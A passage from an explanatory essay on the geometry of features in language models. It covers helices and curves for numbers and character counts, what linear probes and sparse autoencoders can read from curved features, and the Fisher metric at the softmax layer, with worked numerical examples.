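The first nine principal components hold more of the variance than any other nine directions. The helix did better with no more dimensions, so it probably captures what the model uses for addition and not just what varies most. A helix fitted to numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. But the principal components did better than the helix for dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0, so number activations probably have further structure that the helix doesn't capture.

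Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, compared several candidate shapes in the same three models, at the "=" sign just before the answer. For each of several quantities, such as the digits of the answer and the carries, they computed how probable the activations would be under each shape, averaged over the ways of orienting and stretching it. This averaging penalises a complicated shape unless it fits the data sufficiently better than a simpler one. The candidates included a line, a circle, a helix, a torus (two circles with different periods) and a ribbon (a helix whose radius changes with the value). A ribbon or a torus won all 338 comparisons that had a clear winner. An ordinary helix is a ribbon with a constant radius, so this result refines the helix account without contradicting it.

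Other tests by Kumar and colleagues give more reason for caution. In 23 × 17 = 391, the last digit depends only on 3 × 7 = 21, so a curve for the last digit may really be a curve for that smaller product. They removed the directions of such related quantities and fitted the shapes again. They count a shape as belonging to the quantity itself only if the evidence for it grew, which happened in 19% of 1,330 cases. They call the other 81% inherited. This rule is strict, since it counts a shape as inherited even if the evidence for it doesn't change.

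Kumar and colleagues also intervened on the directions each shape occupies (at most five). This had about 61% of the effect of intervening on all the directions that distinguish the quantity's values (typically nine). They did not move activations along the shape, so the experiment shows that these directions matter but not that the shape itself does.

### Characters in a line

A model that predicts text with a fixed line width has to detect when a line is full. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's small model Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters since the last line break. They averaged the activations after an early layer for each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions hold 95% of the variance among these averages, which follow a single curve that twists through all six.

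The model uses this subspace to predict line breaks. When Gurnee and colleagues removed it, predictions got much worse where the next token was a line break and changed little elsewhere. They also took a prompt in which the next word was too long for the line, subtracted the average activation for the actual count, and added the average for a different count. This changed whether the model broke the line, even when they changed only the six dimensions.

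Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, found a similar curve in Llama 3.1 8B. It is simpler than Claude's, since three dimensions hold 96.8% of the variance among the averages. Removing those dimensions made the line breaks much less accurate, while removing three random dimensions had no effect. They also compared individual activations with an ideal helix, made of one circle and a steady rise, which accounted for 69% of the variance (R² = 0.69). Part of the remaining 31% comes from the scatter of individual activations around their averages rather than from a difference in the curve's shape.

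Todd and colleagues also asked whether a cleaner helix would make the model better at the task. The original model placed line breaks an average of 13.5 characters from the right position.

| Change to the model | Fit to the ideal helix (R²) | Average error in characters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 13.5 |
| Training on line breaks | 0.73 | 4.6 |
| Training only to match the helix | 0.93 | 7.3 |

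Training the model to match the helix helped, even though the training didn't specify where the lines should break. But copying the helix coordinates from either trained model into the original one only reduced the error to 12.9, so most of the improvement must come from other changes made during training. The model needs the subspace to count characters, but there is little evidence that the curve in that subspace has to be a perfect helix.

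### The night sky, and how much a fit can show

The shapes so far are all curves, but Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) report a surface in *Sky sphere representation in language models*. They gave seven open models unfinished sentences such as "stargazers spot X right beside", where X was one of 188 stars, constellations and other objects. They then used linear regression to predict each object's position on the celestial sphere from the top eight principal components of the activations, leaving that object out of the fit. In six of the models, predictions from the best layers explained about 65–85% of the variance and had a median error of 12–21°, compared with a typical constellation's radius of 10–15°.

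A good fit to a sphere doesn't rule out a flat star chart, since the two share some coordinates. But a flat chart has to cut the sky somewhere, which puts some neighbouring stars on opposite edges, and Berdnikov and Liokumovich found no sign of such a cut in the distances between activations.

The experiments did not intervene on the sphere, so we don't know whether the models use it. The sphere was much weaker when the sentences concerned an object's age or temperature instead of its neighbours. It was also least visible in gpt-oss-120b, even though that model can place over 70% of the objects to within 1° when asked for their coordinates, so those answers probably come from something other than the sphere.

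A regression of this kind is also weak evidence about distances in the original activations, because a linear map can turn an ellipse into a circle or a squashed ball into a sphere. Likewise, the circular map that Engels and colleagues fitted shows that the days form a loop in the right order, but not that they are equally spaced.

Different shapes can fit about equally well. In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025) wrote down the distances that a circle, a line, a semicircle or a set of clusters would imply, and looked for the linear projection of the activations that best reproduced each set of distances. Calendar dates formed a circle, but the scores of different shapes are often close, so they used statistical tests to choose between them. Adding noise to the subspaces they found made the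 models worse at questions about time, while the same noise in random subspaces made almost no difference.

| Shape | What an intervention supports | What rests on a fit or projection |
|---|---|---|
| Weekday and month circles | The position on the circle sets the starting day or month (Engels and colleagues) | Any meaning for points between the days |
| Number helix | Points on the fitted helix can stand in for real activations in addition (Kantamneni and Tegmark) | That the formula is complete |
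| Ribbons and tori in arithmetic | The directions they occupy affect the answer (Kumar and colleagues) | The choice of shape |
| Character-count curve | The subspace controls line breaks (Gurnee and colleagues, Todd and colleagues) | The ideal helix |
| Circle of calendar dates | Noise in the subspace harms reasoning about time (Tiblias and colleagues) | The choice of shape |
| Night-sky sphere | Nothing yet | The whole shape (Berdnikov and Liokumovich) |

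### Why curved shapes arise

One explanation is that the shapes come from the statistics of text. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) observe that how often two months occur near each other depends mainly on the time between them, so January and March occur together about as often as June and August. They show that this symmetry is enough to produce a circle in word embedding models, which give each word one vector and learn only from which words occur together.

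The four seasons make a small example. Suppose each season has an association of 1 with itself, 0.5 with each neighbouring season and 0 with the opposite one. A word embedding model looks for vectors whose inner products match these numbers. Every season has the same average association, 0.5, and subtracting it leaves 0.5, 0 and −0.5. Four vectors of length 0.71 match these values exactly if they point in four directions at right angles:

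spring (0.71, 0), summer (0, 0.71), autumn (−0.71, 0), winter (0, −0.71)

The seasons lie on a circle in the right order, although nothing in the calculation mentions a circle.

With more words, the general solution is a series of sine and cosine waves. Karkada and colleagues work out their sizes for the case where association falls off exponentially with time. If σ is the time over which it falls to about a third, as a fraction of half a cycle, the wave that repeats n times per cycle has a size proportional to

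1 / √(1 + σ²π²n²)

For σ = 1, the second wave is 52% as large as the first and the third is 35% as large. The two largest dimensions therefore show a plain circle, and the smaller waves appear as ripples in the other dimensions. For a sequence that doesn't wrap around, such as the years of a century, the curve is open but also has ripples.

Karkada and colleagues deleted all the co-occurrences between months from the statistics of English Wikipedia, and the months still formed a circle in the right order (they left out "May", which has another meaning). Many other words, such as "ski" and "beach", are seasonal, and their associations with the months are enough to reproduce the circle.

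The proofs cover only simple word vectors, but the predicted shapes also match activations in large language models. The theory doesn't cover the effects of context, which can be large. It also doesn't require a model to use the circle for anything, which fits with GPT-2 having circles but failing at the questions.

Gurnee and colleagues explain the character-count curve, which bends through a few dimensions, as a compromise. To break lines in the right place, the model must distinguish a count of 41 from 42. Giving every count its own dimension would use too much of the space, while putting them all on a straight line would leave neighbouring counts too close together.

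To see how much bending helps, suppose there are 120 counts and no activation may be longer than 1. On a straight line from −1 to 1, neighbouring counts are 0.017 apart. On a circle of radius 1, they are 0.052 apart. Now use six dimensions and let the activation run around three circles at once, completing one turn on the first, two on the second and three on the third:

(1/√3) · (cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ, cos 3θ, sin 3θ)

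Its length is still 1, but neighbouring counts are now 0.113 apart, almost seven times as far as on the line. (This curve closes on itself, unlike the real one.)

The drawback is that distance no longer always grows with the difference in count. Two counts that differ by 30 are 1.63 apart, two that differ by 40 are only 1.41 apart, and two that differ by 60 are 1.63 apart again. These rises and falls, the ripples, do little harm to a model that only has to tell nearby counts apart, but they matter to a researcher who uses distance to judge how different two counts are.

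Both explanations can be true, since training on text provides the statistics and the need to predict line breaks. The first is better supported for words with a natural order, because it predicts the shape from data that researchers can measure separately.

### What straight-line distance gets wrong

How much a curve distorts straight-line distance depends on its shape. On the weekday circle from the first section, the straight-line distance between two days that are k days apart is 2 sin(πk/7), which gives 0.87 for one day, 1.56 for two and 1.95 for three. The distance for three days is only 2.25 times the distance for one, but the order is correct. Ranking Monday's nearest neighbours by distance or by cosine therefore gives the right list, and an error arises only if someone treats the distances as amounts of time.

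On a helix, even the order can be wrong. Suppose the number n lies at

(cos(2πn/10), sin(2πn/10), 0.05n)

so that the helix has radius 1, completes a turn every ten numbers and rises by 0.05 per number. Two numbers k apart are then √(4 sin²(πk/10) + (0.05k)²) apart in a straight line.

| From 0 to | Straight line | Along the helix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 1.18 | 1.26 |
| 5 | 2.02 | 3.15 |
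| 10 | 0.50 | 6.30 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 12.61 |

By straight-line distance, 0 is closer to 10 than to 1, and closer to 20 than to 2. For straight-line distance to always grow with the difference between two numbers, the helix would have to rise about 0.29 per number, nearly six times as much as it does.

Straight-line distance is misleading for comparing sizes here. A researcher who used it to look for the numbers closest in size to 0 would find 10 first, and might conclude that the model confuses the two. But 0 and 10 are interchangeable when working out the last digit of a sum or deciding whether a number is even, so it is useful for them to be close together. Distance along the helix would be the wrong choice for these tasks, since it puts 10 ten times as far from 0 as 1 is.

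Kantamneni and Tegmark found the same kind of pattern in real models, with both Euclidean distance and cosine similarity between number activations rising and falling periodically. How much this disrupts the order of the numbers depends on the sizes of the circles. In their fits, circles with longer periods were larger, which helps keep distant numbers apart.

### When cosine similarity recovers distance along a curve

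Although cosines between distant points can mislead, cosines between nearby points may be all we need. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, prove that under certain conditions they determine distances along the whole curve. They treat a feature as a set of values with a distance d between them, such as the number of days between two dates. They assume that each value has its own unit vector, and that the vector changes continuously with the value. They also assume that for nearby values the cosine depends only on the distance:

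cos(u, v) = g(d²)

where g is a smooth function that decreases at 0. It must be the same function everywhere on the curve, but we don't need to know what it is.

The proof rests on the fact that the squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 − 2 cos(u, v). For identical values the cosine is 1, so g(0) = 1, and for nearby values g(d²) is about 1 + g′(0)d². The distance between the vectors is therefore about

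‖u − v‖ ≈ √(−2g′(0)) · d

We can find the length of any path along the curve by adding up many short steps. It equals the length of the matching path through the feature's values times the constant √(−2g′(0)). On the weekday circle, with d in days, the constant is 2π/7, or 0.90 per day, which is the distance along the circle that we found before.

Modell and colleagues tested this by linking each point to its nearest neighbours and measuring the shortest route through the links. For dates in an OpenAI text-embedding model, this route length had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of days between them. Colours fitted a colour wheel less well. For the years 1900–1999 in GPT-2, the order along the curve was almost perfect, but the distances were not proportional to the number of years. The distances became proportional, with a correlation of 0.99, when they replaced each year with log(2019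 − year), where 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released. On this scale, the distance from 1990 to 1999 is almost five times the distance from 1900 to 1909. It's plausible that a model would distinguish recent years more finely, but they chose this scale after the simpler one had failed, so the 0.99 is weaker evidence than if they had chosen it in advance.

The method can also go wrong when a curve passes close to itself. On the helix above, the nearest neighbour of 0 is 10, so the shortest route through the links would go directly between them, giving a distance of 0.50 instead of 6.30. Modell and colleagues report enormous errors from such shortcuts and say they often have to remove links by hand.

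The theorem also requires a continuous range of values. If weekdays are seven separate states, as Gupta and colleagues argue, there is no path between them to measure. We can still add up the straight-line distances between consecutive days, but the theorem doesn't imply that the total matters to the model's computation.

The assumption about cosines is partly an assumption about the metric. Stretching one axis of the weekday plane turns the circle into an ellipse, and the cosine between consecutive days then varies around the week. If the assumption holds in the original coordinates, that is some evidence that the Euclidean inner product suits the feature. But for the text embeddings, Modell and colleagues had to project onto the first few principal components before simple distances like these fitted. The components they left out often had clear structure too, which suggests that similarity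 in the model depends on more than the number of days between two dates.

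## What linear probes can read from a curved feature

Researchers often look for a feature by training a linear probe, which can succeed whether the feature is curved or straight. If the feature is a circle, we can work out exactly what the probe reads.

Put the seven weekdays on a circle of radius 1 around zero, with Monday at 0° and each later day another 51.4° round. The activation at angle θ is (cos θ, sin θ). A probe whose weights have length 1 and point at angle φ gives the score

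wᵀh = cos φ cos θ + sin φ sin θ = cos(θ − φ)

The score depends on how far a day is from φ, but not on which side of φ it lies. If the probe points at Monday, then Monday scores 1, Tuesday and Sunday both score 0.62, Wednesday and Saturday −0.22, and Thursday and Friday −0.90. Turning the probe a little breaks the ties but doesn't put the days in calendar order. At φ = 12.9°, the order from highest to lowest score is Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday.

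A second probe at right angles to the first resolves the ambiguity. The two scores are then cos θ and sin θ, and only one angle has both values. Tuesday's scores are (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday's are (0.62, −0.78). The two linear probes together therefore determine the day, though neither does alone. Recovering the angle from their scores takes an arctangent, which is not a linear operation.

To classify days, we add a threshold. The threshold cuts the circle with a straight line, so the days on one side always form a single arc. A probe that points midway between Saturday and Sunday gives both of them 0.90 and no other day more than 0.22, so a threshold of 0.5 picks out the weekend. But no probe can separate Monday and Thursday from the other five days, because the straight line from Monday to Thursday crosses the one from Tuesday to Friday. Scores change steadily along a straight line, so the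 crossing point would have to score above the threshold because Monday and Thursday do, and below it because Tuesday and Friday do.

This limit comes from having only two dimensions, and extra bends that take the curve into more dimensions increase what a linear probe can read. If the four seasons are evenly spaced in order around a circle in a plane, no linear probe can separate spring and autumn from summer and winter. But if the activation has a third coordinate equal to cos 2θ, like the ripples in the previous section, where θ is the angle from spring, a probe can separate the two pairs using that coordinate, which is 1 for spring and autumn and −1 for summer and winter.

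### Probe accuracy and shape

A single day is an arc by itself, so seven probes, one for each day, can identify every day on the circle without error. The same is true of values on a straight line. Take three values at the points (−1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and give each its own probe:

| Probe weights | Score at (−1, 1) | Score at (0, 1) | Score at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
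| (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | −1 | 0 | 1 |

A multiclass probe has one weight vector per value and predicts the value with the highest score. The highest score in each column belongs to the right value, so the probe is 100% accurate. A yes-or-no probe for the middle value would fail, because no threshold separates it from both neighbours. Seven well-separated clusters in no particular order would also give a multiclass probe perfect accuracy, so a researcher who knows only that a probe is 100% accurate can't tell whether the values lie on a circle, on a line or in clusters.

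The angles between the probes don't show how the values are arranged either. In the table, neighbouring probes are perpendicular and the outer two point in opposite directions, yet the three values lie on a straight line. This happens because a probe's weights depend on the other values it is trained to distinguish from its own, as well as on where its own value lies. Someone who found that two of these probes had a cosine of 0 might wrongly conclude that they read unrelated features rather than neighbouring values of the same feature.

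Curves can have the same effect. Suppose the weekdays run around three circles at once, like the character counts in the previous section. Every pair of days then has a cosine similarity of −0.17, so probes that point at Monday and Tuesday are no more alike than probes that point at Monday and Thursday. A plot of the first circle would still show the seven days in order.

### Which functions of a concept a probe can read

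These examples follow one rule. Suppose an activation depends on a concept's value z as

h(z) = c + u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + …

where c and the vectors u are fixed and the functions f vary with z. A probe's score is then

wᵀh(z) + b = (wᵀu₁) f₁(z) + (wᵀu₂) f₂(z) + … + a constant

If the vectors u are linearly independent, a linear probe can read any weighted sum of the functions f, plus a constant, and nothing else. On the circle, these functions are cos θ and sin θ. On the number helix in GPT-J, they include cos(πa), which is 1 when a is even and −1 when a is odd. A single probe can therefore read whether a number is even, which it could not do if the numbers lay on a straight line.

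Yocum, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields*, prove a related theorem about features that are themselves functions. A belief about the day of the week, for example, assigns a number to every day. They read such a feature with a linear field probe, which has a weight vector Ψ(z) for each value z and gives an activation h the score hᵀΨ(z). They prove that the geometry of the vectors Ψ(z) determines which functions the activations can represent linearly. If the vectors lie on a circle, with Ψ(z) = (cos z, sin z), an activation of length r at angle θ gives the scores r cos(z − θ). These scores have only one peak, so they can express "probably Monday" but not "either Monday or Thursday".

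An ordinary probe starts from a target that the researcher has chosen, such as the year. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, lets the probe search for the target too. The method looks for a function f and weights w and b that make

E[(f(z) − wᵀh − b)²]

as small as possible. It requires f to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, since otherwise f = 0 would be a perfect and useless answer, and it penalises functions that wiggle. It then finds the next most readable function that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

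Modell applied this to Llama 2 7B, using the titles of 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020. Halfway through the model, the most readable function was close to the year itself, but several others were also readable. Rotating the top five into a simpler form gave functions that roughly separate the decades, with R² between 0.34 and 0.44 on held-out titles. A linear probe can pick out a middle decade such as the 1980s because the years lie on a curve. If they lay on a straight line, no threshold could separate the 1980s from the decades on both sides. For 17,381 places in the United States, many of the functions picked out individual states.

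The proof behind the method assumes that the concept is independent of everything else in the activation. This is doubtful for songs and films, since genres and artists come and go, so a probe for the 1960s may partly detect the style of the music. Still, there is some evidence that the model uses the curve. When Modell added vectors from the curve to the activations at layers up to about 15, the model more often gave a release year close to the target.

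### Two meanings of "linear"

Modell concludes that curved features are compatible with the linear representation hypothesis. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, find similar curves and describe them as outside its scope. They disagree about the hypothesis more than about the curves. In the narrow sense, it gives every concept one direction. In the broad sense, an activation is a sum of parts

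h = p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + …

where each part stays in its own small subspace but may trace a curve or a surface inside it. Engels and colleagues accept that their weekday circle is linear in the broad sense but not in the narrow one.

The broad sense needs a rule for what counts as one part, because we could take any two ordinary features and call the pair a two-dimensional feature. Engels and colleagues propose a test. They call a feature reducible if we can rotate and shift its axes so that it splits into two pieces, a and b, in one of two ways:

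1. The pieces are statistically independent, so that knowing a reveals nothing about b. Their example is the latitude and longitude of places.
2. The pieces are never active together. Their example is a set of dog breeds, each with its own direction.

A feature that splits in neither way is irreducible. The circle is irreducible because its coordinates constrain each other, however the axes are rotated. If the first coordinate is 0.8, the second must be 0.6 or −0.6, and if the first is 0, the second must be 1 or −1.

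Real activations never satisfy such definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores. The first is the lowest mutual information between the coordinates under any rotation, where mutual information measures how much knowing one coordinate helps predict the other. The second is the largest share of points that fits inside a narrow band around a straight line. At the band width they use, a band can hold at most about 22% of the points on a perfect circle. If the points came from two features that were never active together, each active half the time, at least 50% would fit in one band. On both scores, the weekday points looked less reducible than typical groups of points.

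The test assumes Euclidean geometry because it only allows rotations. Suppose two independent features are each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and their directions are 60° apart. Their sums fill a parallelogram, and no rotation makes its coordinates independent. The test would classify this as an irreducible two-dimensional feature, although it's the sum of two one-dimensional features. Whitening the points first would fix this by making the two directions perpendicular.

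*How to track your tangent space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) gives another way to separate straight parts from curved ones, which is to project the activation onto the tangent space, the flat surface that touches the set of activations at that point. Suppose the activation is (cos θ, sin θ, a), a weekday circle plus an ordinary feature of strength a. A small change of day moves it along (−sin θ, cos θ, 0), and a small change in strength moves it along (0, 0, 1). These two directions span the tangent space, and projecting the activation onto it gives (0, 0, a). The projection keeps the ordinary feature because a ray from zero points along its own tangent, and it removes the circle because a circle's radius is perpendicular to its tangent.

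Mackey and colleagues tried this on a small network that uses two circles to add numbers modulo 53 and also copies a separate list of eight numbers. When they kept only the tangent part of the activations, the network still copied the list but did no better than chance at addition. When they kept only the remainder, it added perfectly but copied badly. The split is this clean only for circles and spheres centred on zero. The method also depends on the metric and the location of zero. Mackey and colleagues justify the usual choices by citing RMSNorm and the way layers add to the residual stream.

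They then applied the method to three language models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, using a fixed linear map that translates activations into words. On four of six sets of test prompts, the tangent part did at least as well as the whole activation in every model. But on arithmetic, the remainder did better than the whole activation in OLMo-2 7B, and neither part did as well as the two together in Llama 3.2 3B. These results suggest that most of what the map can read behaves like ordinary directions, though a fixed linear map may miss much of what a curved feature encodes.

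I think the best argument for the broad sense comes from the architecture. The parts of a transformer read the residual stream by multiplying it by weight matrices. A matrix can pick out the plane that contains the weekday circle and discard the rest of the activation, whatever shape the days form in that plane. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) goes further and argues that any feature a transformer reads through such a linear interface must lie in a subspace that stays the same across contexts. On this view, curvature inside a subspace is not a problem as long as the subspaces stay fixed and the parts add.

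The broad sense of "feature" risks explaining too much. In the discussion under *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a LessWrong essay, its author remarks that a vaguer definition of "feature" could rescue the hypothesis from counterexamples, and that this is a common move. Every set of activations lies in some linear subspace, even if that subspace is the whole space. The broad hypothesis therefore has real content only if the parts are small and add up, which researchers can test.

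### A curved surface of means and spreads

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of random whole numbers from 0 to 999, drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. After about 100 numbers, the model's predicted distribution for the next number has nearly the same mean and spread as the list. The researchers varied μ from 300 to 700 with σ fixed at 100, then σ from 20 to 200 with μ fixed at 500. In each case the activations followed a smooth curve, and the two curves were roughly perpendicular.

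A multiclass probe distinguished nine means with 87% accuracy at the first layer and 99% at the last, compared with 11% for guessing. Its weight vectors rotated gradually as the mean increased. A separate probe that distinguished means of 300 and 350 performed worse on values further from these, which Sarfati and colleagues interpret as a sign of curvature.

The probes alone don't establish curvature. In the three-point example above, the weight vectors turned by 90° from one value to the next although the values lay on a straight line. A probe that separates 300 from 350 with a threshold near 325 would also put 400 and 450 on the same side as 350, even if one direction encoded every mean. Sarfati and colleagues stress that the geometry of the probes differs from the geometry of the activations. Their plots of the activations and their interventions are better evidence of curvature.

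One intervention added half the difference between the average activations for means of 700 and 300 to activations for a mean of 300. This moved the predicted mean towards 500, as intended, but also made the predicted spread much too large. Moving along a curve fitted through the averages kept the spread close to 100. Another intervention moved activations along the probes' weight vectors, which requires an assumption about the metric (see the next section). Moving in a single fixed direction again disturbed the spread, while turning along with the probes kept it fairly steady, but only for means between about 300 and 500.

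A public replication reproduced the curves, the pattern of probe accuracy and both kinds of intervention. Sarfati and colleagues had also reported that they could closely predict the weight vector for an intermediate mean from its neighbours, but the replication found a much weaker match, even with the original code. It also found that an apparent drop in the number of dimensions the probes span at the last layer disappeared with a different training algorithm, so some of the geometry of probes comes from how researchers fit them.

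To find out whether mean and spread are separate parts that add, Sarfati and colleagues used the two curves to predict the activations for other combinations:

h(μ, σ) ≈ h(500, 100) + u(μ) + v(σ)

u is the change along the first curve, and v is the change along the second. The predictions did not match the real averages, and in the replication the errors were largest where both values were far from 500 and 100.

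The likely explanation is the shape of the output. To produce a normal distribution, the model must give each number n a score of −(n − μ)²/2σ², up to a constant. Raising the mean by 100 then changes the difference between the scores of neighbouring numbers by 100/σ², which is 0.01 when σ is 100 and 0.04 when σ is 50. If the last activation were the sum of one part for the mean and another for the spread, this change would be the same at every spread, apart from any effect of the final normalisation.

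The broad hypothesis is consistent with this if mean and spread together count as one two-dimensional feature, which may have any shape. But that means choosing the parts after seeing which ones add. The hypothesis would have stronger support if a test like that of Engels and colleagues identified the parts in advance.

### Sparse autoencoders split curves into pieces

The sparse autoencoders from the previous section rebuild each activation from a few dictionary vectors:

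h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, with no z below 0 and most of them equal to 0

Researchers usually interpret each dictionary vector d as one feature, which fits the narrow sense of "linear". On the weekday circle, three dictionary vectors 120° apart can rebuild every day. If one of them points at Monday, Monday needs only that vector and every other day needs two, an average of 1.86. With seven vectors, one for each day, every day needs only one. Training favours solutions with few active vectors, so it favours splitting the circle into seven pieces if the dictionary has room.

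Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three outcomes. In compact capture, a small, fixed group of vectors can reconstruct the whole curve, using about as many vectors as the curve has dimensions. In shattering, almost every region of the curve has its own vectors. In dilution, which lies between the two, many vectors cover overlapping regions, and no small group can reconstruct the whole curve.

The first test of autoencoders used artificial data built from 48 known shapes of eight kinds, including circles, helices, spheres and Möbius strips. The shapes had random orientations in 128 dimensions, and each data point was a sum of points from a few of them, plus noise. An autoencoder with 512 dictionary vectors came closest to compact capture when it used about four at a time. It shattered the shapes when it used fewer vectors and diluted them when it used more.

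Then they trained five types of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 million tokens of text, and kept only those that explained over 85% of the variance. For known curves, such as those for weekdays, years and colours, they picked dictionary vectors one at a time, each time choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. They found dilution, meaning that the explained variance kept rising well after the number of vectors passed the number of dimensions the curve occupies, and only then levelled off.

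Single vectors covered only parts of a curve. On the curve for years, some were active for years ending in a particular digit, while others responded to the decade. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary of the study for general readers, gives the example of a temperature curve, where a feature labelled "Cold weather and its effects" is active at one end and a feature for extreme heat at the other. Both labels are accurate, but neither shows that the model has a temperature scale.

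Mackey and colleagues saw a similar split in their small network, where an autoencoder used 22 of its 28 vectors to cover the two circles and only 6 for the list of eight numbers.

An autoencoder that reconstructs the activations accurately preserves the curve, but it is hard to tell which of its vectors belong together. Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle by grouping vectors by cosine similarity. This method can also fail, because three vectors 120° apart can together represent one circle even though each pair has a cosine of −0.5.

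Bhalla and colleagues instead looked at which vectors are active at the same time. They fitted an Ising model, which comes from the physics of magnets and assigns a coupling to every pair of vectors. The coupling is positive if the two are active together more often than the rest of the dictionary would explain, and negative if less often. A strong coupling of either sign can mean that two vectors belong to the same curve. Vectors that jointly span a curve are active together, while vectors that each cover a different part of it are active at different times.

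The couplings clearly separated nine vectors into three groups, with three vectors each for colours, weekdays and temperature. A simpler measure of how often vectors are active together also separated them, but cosine similarity did not. This was a small test, but the method also worked without labels on a whole autoencoder. It recovered temperature, colours and political bias, and found a new group that seems to track measurement error in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues still call the method a workaround, because many vectors respond to more than one thing, which blurs the groups.

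They also suggest that tiling explains two common problems with sparse autoencoders. Separate training runs often find different features, which makes sense if there are many equally good ways to divide the same curve. Pushing an activation along one dictionary vector also often works poorly, perhaps because it moves the activation off the curve. Their experiments don't test either explanation directly. In later work, Goodfire proposes block-sparse featurizers, which treat groups of vectors as units so that one unit can represent a multidimensional feature. Goodfire reports that, on artificial data with known shapes, these featurizers recover the shapes better than a standard autoencoder.

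## The Fisher metric at the softmax layer

In a language model, we can write down an output-based metric exactly only at the last activation h, because only the softmax separates h from the probabilities. If two activations count as close when they give similar predictions, we can measure a small step by the KL divergence it produces. This is claim (b) from the first section, and it doesn't depend on whether any feature is curved.

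### From KL divergence to a metric

We can write the softmax as

P(y | h) = exp(hᵀγ_y − A(h)), with A(h) = log Σ exp(hᵀγ_y′)

A is the log-normaliser, the amount we have to subtract from every score to make the probabilities add up to 1. When h moves to h + δ, the log-probability of token y rises by δᵀγ_y and falls by the change in A. The KL divergence is the average fall in log-probability, weighted by the original probabilities, so

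KL(P_h ‖ P_h+δ) = A(h + δ) − A(h) − δᵀφ(h), with φ(h) = Σ P(y | h) γ_y

Here φ(h) is the average token vector under the current prediction. It is also the gradient of A, so the right-hand side is the gap between A and its tangent at h, after a step δ. This gap is a Bregman divergence. *Information Geometry for the Working Information Theorist* (Mishra, Kumar and Wong, 2023) derives the same result for all exponential families, a class of distributions that includes the softmax and the normal distribution.

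For a small step, the gap between a function and its tangent is half the second derivative times the step squared. In many dimensions this becomes

KL ≈ ½ δᵀG(h)δ, with G(h) = Σ P(y | h) (γ_y − φ(h))(γ_y − φ(h))ᵀ

The Fisher metric G(h) is the covariance of the token vectors, with each token weighted by its current probability, whereas the causal inner product weights all tokens equally. The squared length of a step δ is the variance of the score changes δᵀγ_y under the current prediction. A step that raises every score by the same amount has length zero, because it doesn't change the softmax output. Changes of coordinates that preserve the outputs also preserve these variances, so they don't change the length.

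### Three tokens

Suppose there are three tokens with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and their vectors are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The entries of h are then the scores themselves (also called logits), and the metric is

| | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 1 | 0.0900 | −0.0810 | −0.0090 |
| Score 2 | −0.0810 | 0.0819 | −0.0009 |
| Score 3 | −0.0090 | −0.0009 | 0.0099 |

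Each diagonal entry is p(1 − p). Raising any one score by 1 is always a Euclidean distance of 1, but the resulting KL divergence is, to second order, ½p(1 − p), which is 0.045 for the first token, 0.041 for the second and 0.005 for the third. The third token is so unlikely that making it almost three times as likely hardly changes the prediction.

Angles also change. Raising the first score and raising the second are perpendicular steps in Euclidean geometry, but under G the cosine of the angle between them is −0.94. Raising either score takes probability mostly from the other token, so the two steps have nearly opposite effects.

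The metric also depends on the prediction. If all three tokens had probability 1/3, raising any one score by 1 would give an estimated KL divergence of 0.111. If the probabilities were 0.998, 0.001 and 0.001, the estimate would be 0.001 for the first token and 0.0005 for each of the others. The estimate for the same step can therefore be over a hundred times as large when the model is uncertain as when it is confident.

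These values are approximations, and a step of 1 is too large for them to be accurate. With the original probabilities, the exact KL divergences are 0.035, 0.054 and 0.007, so the approximation ranks the first two tokens in the wrong order. For steps of 0.1, it is within about 4% of the exact divergence and ranks the tokens correctly. A large intervention therefore has to be split into small steps, with G recomputed for each.

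### What the metric leaves out

One reason to use the Fisher metric is that if we split each token into two equally likely versions that carry no extra information, the Fisher distance between two lists of probabilities stays the same, while the squared Euclidean distance halves. Mishra and colleagues cite a theorem by Chentsov that, up to a constant factor, the Fisher metric is the only metric on distributions unaffected by all changes of this kind.

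But the Fisher metric ignores which tokens have similar meanings. If "large" and "purple" are equally likely, moving 1% of the probability from "big" to "large" covers the same distance as moving it from "big" to "purple". Mishra and colleagues describe this as a general problem with divergences based on probability ratios, which ignore how close the outcomes are, and discuss optimal transport as an alternative that takes closeness into account. A researcher who cares more about meaning than exact wording might therefore want a different metric, even at the last layer.

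### Two kinds of straight line

*The Information Geometry of Softmax*, by Park and colleagues, describes each prediction with two sets of coordinates. The primal coordinates are the activation h, and the dual coordinates are the average token vector φ(h). In the three-token example, the dual coordinates are the three probabilities. A small step δ in primal coordinates is a step G(h)δ in dual coordinates.

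A path that is straight in one set of coordinates is usually curved in the other, so there are two ways to go straight from one prediction to another. Along the primal line, the probabilities are proportional to

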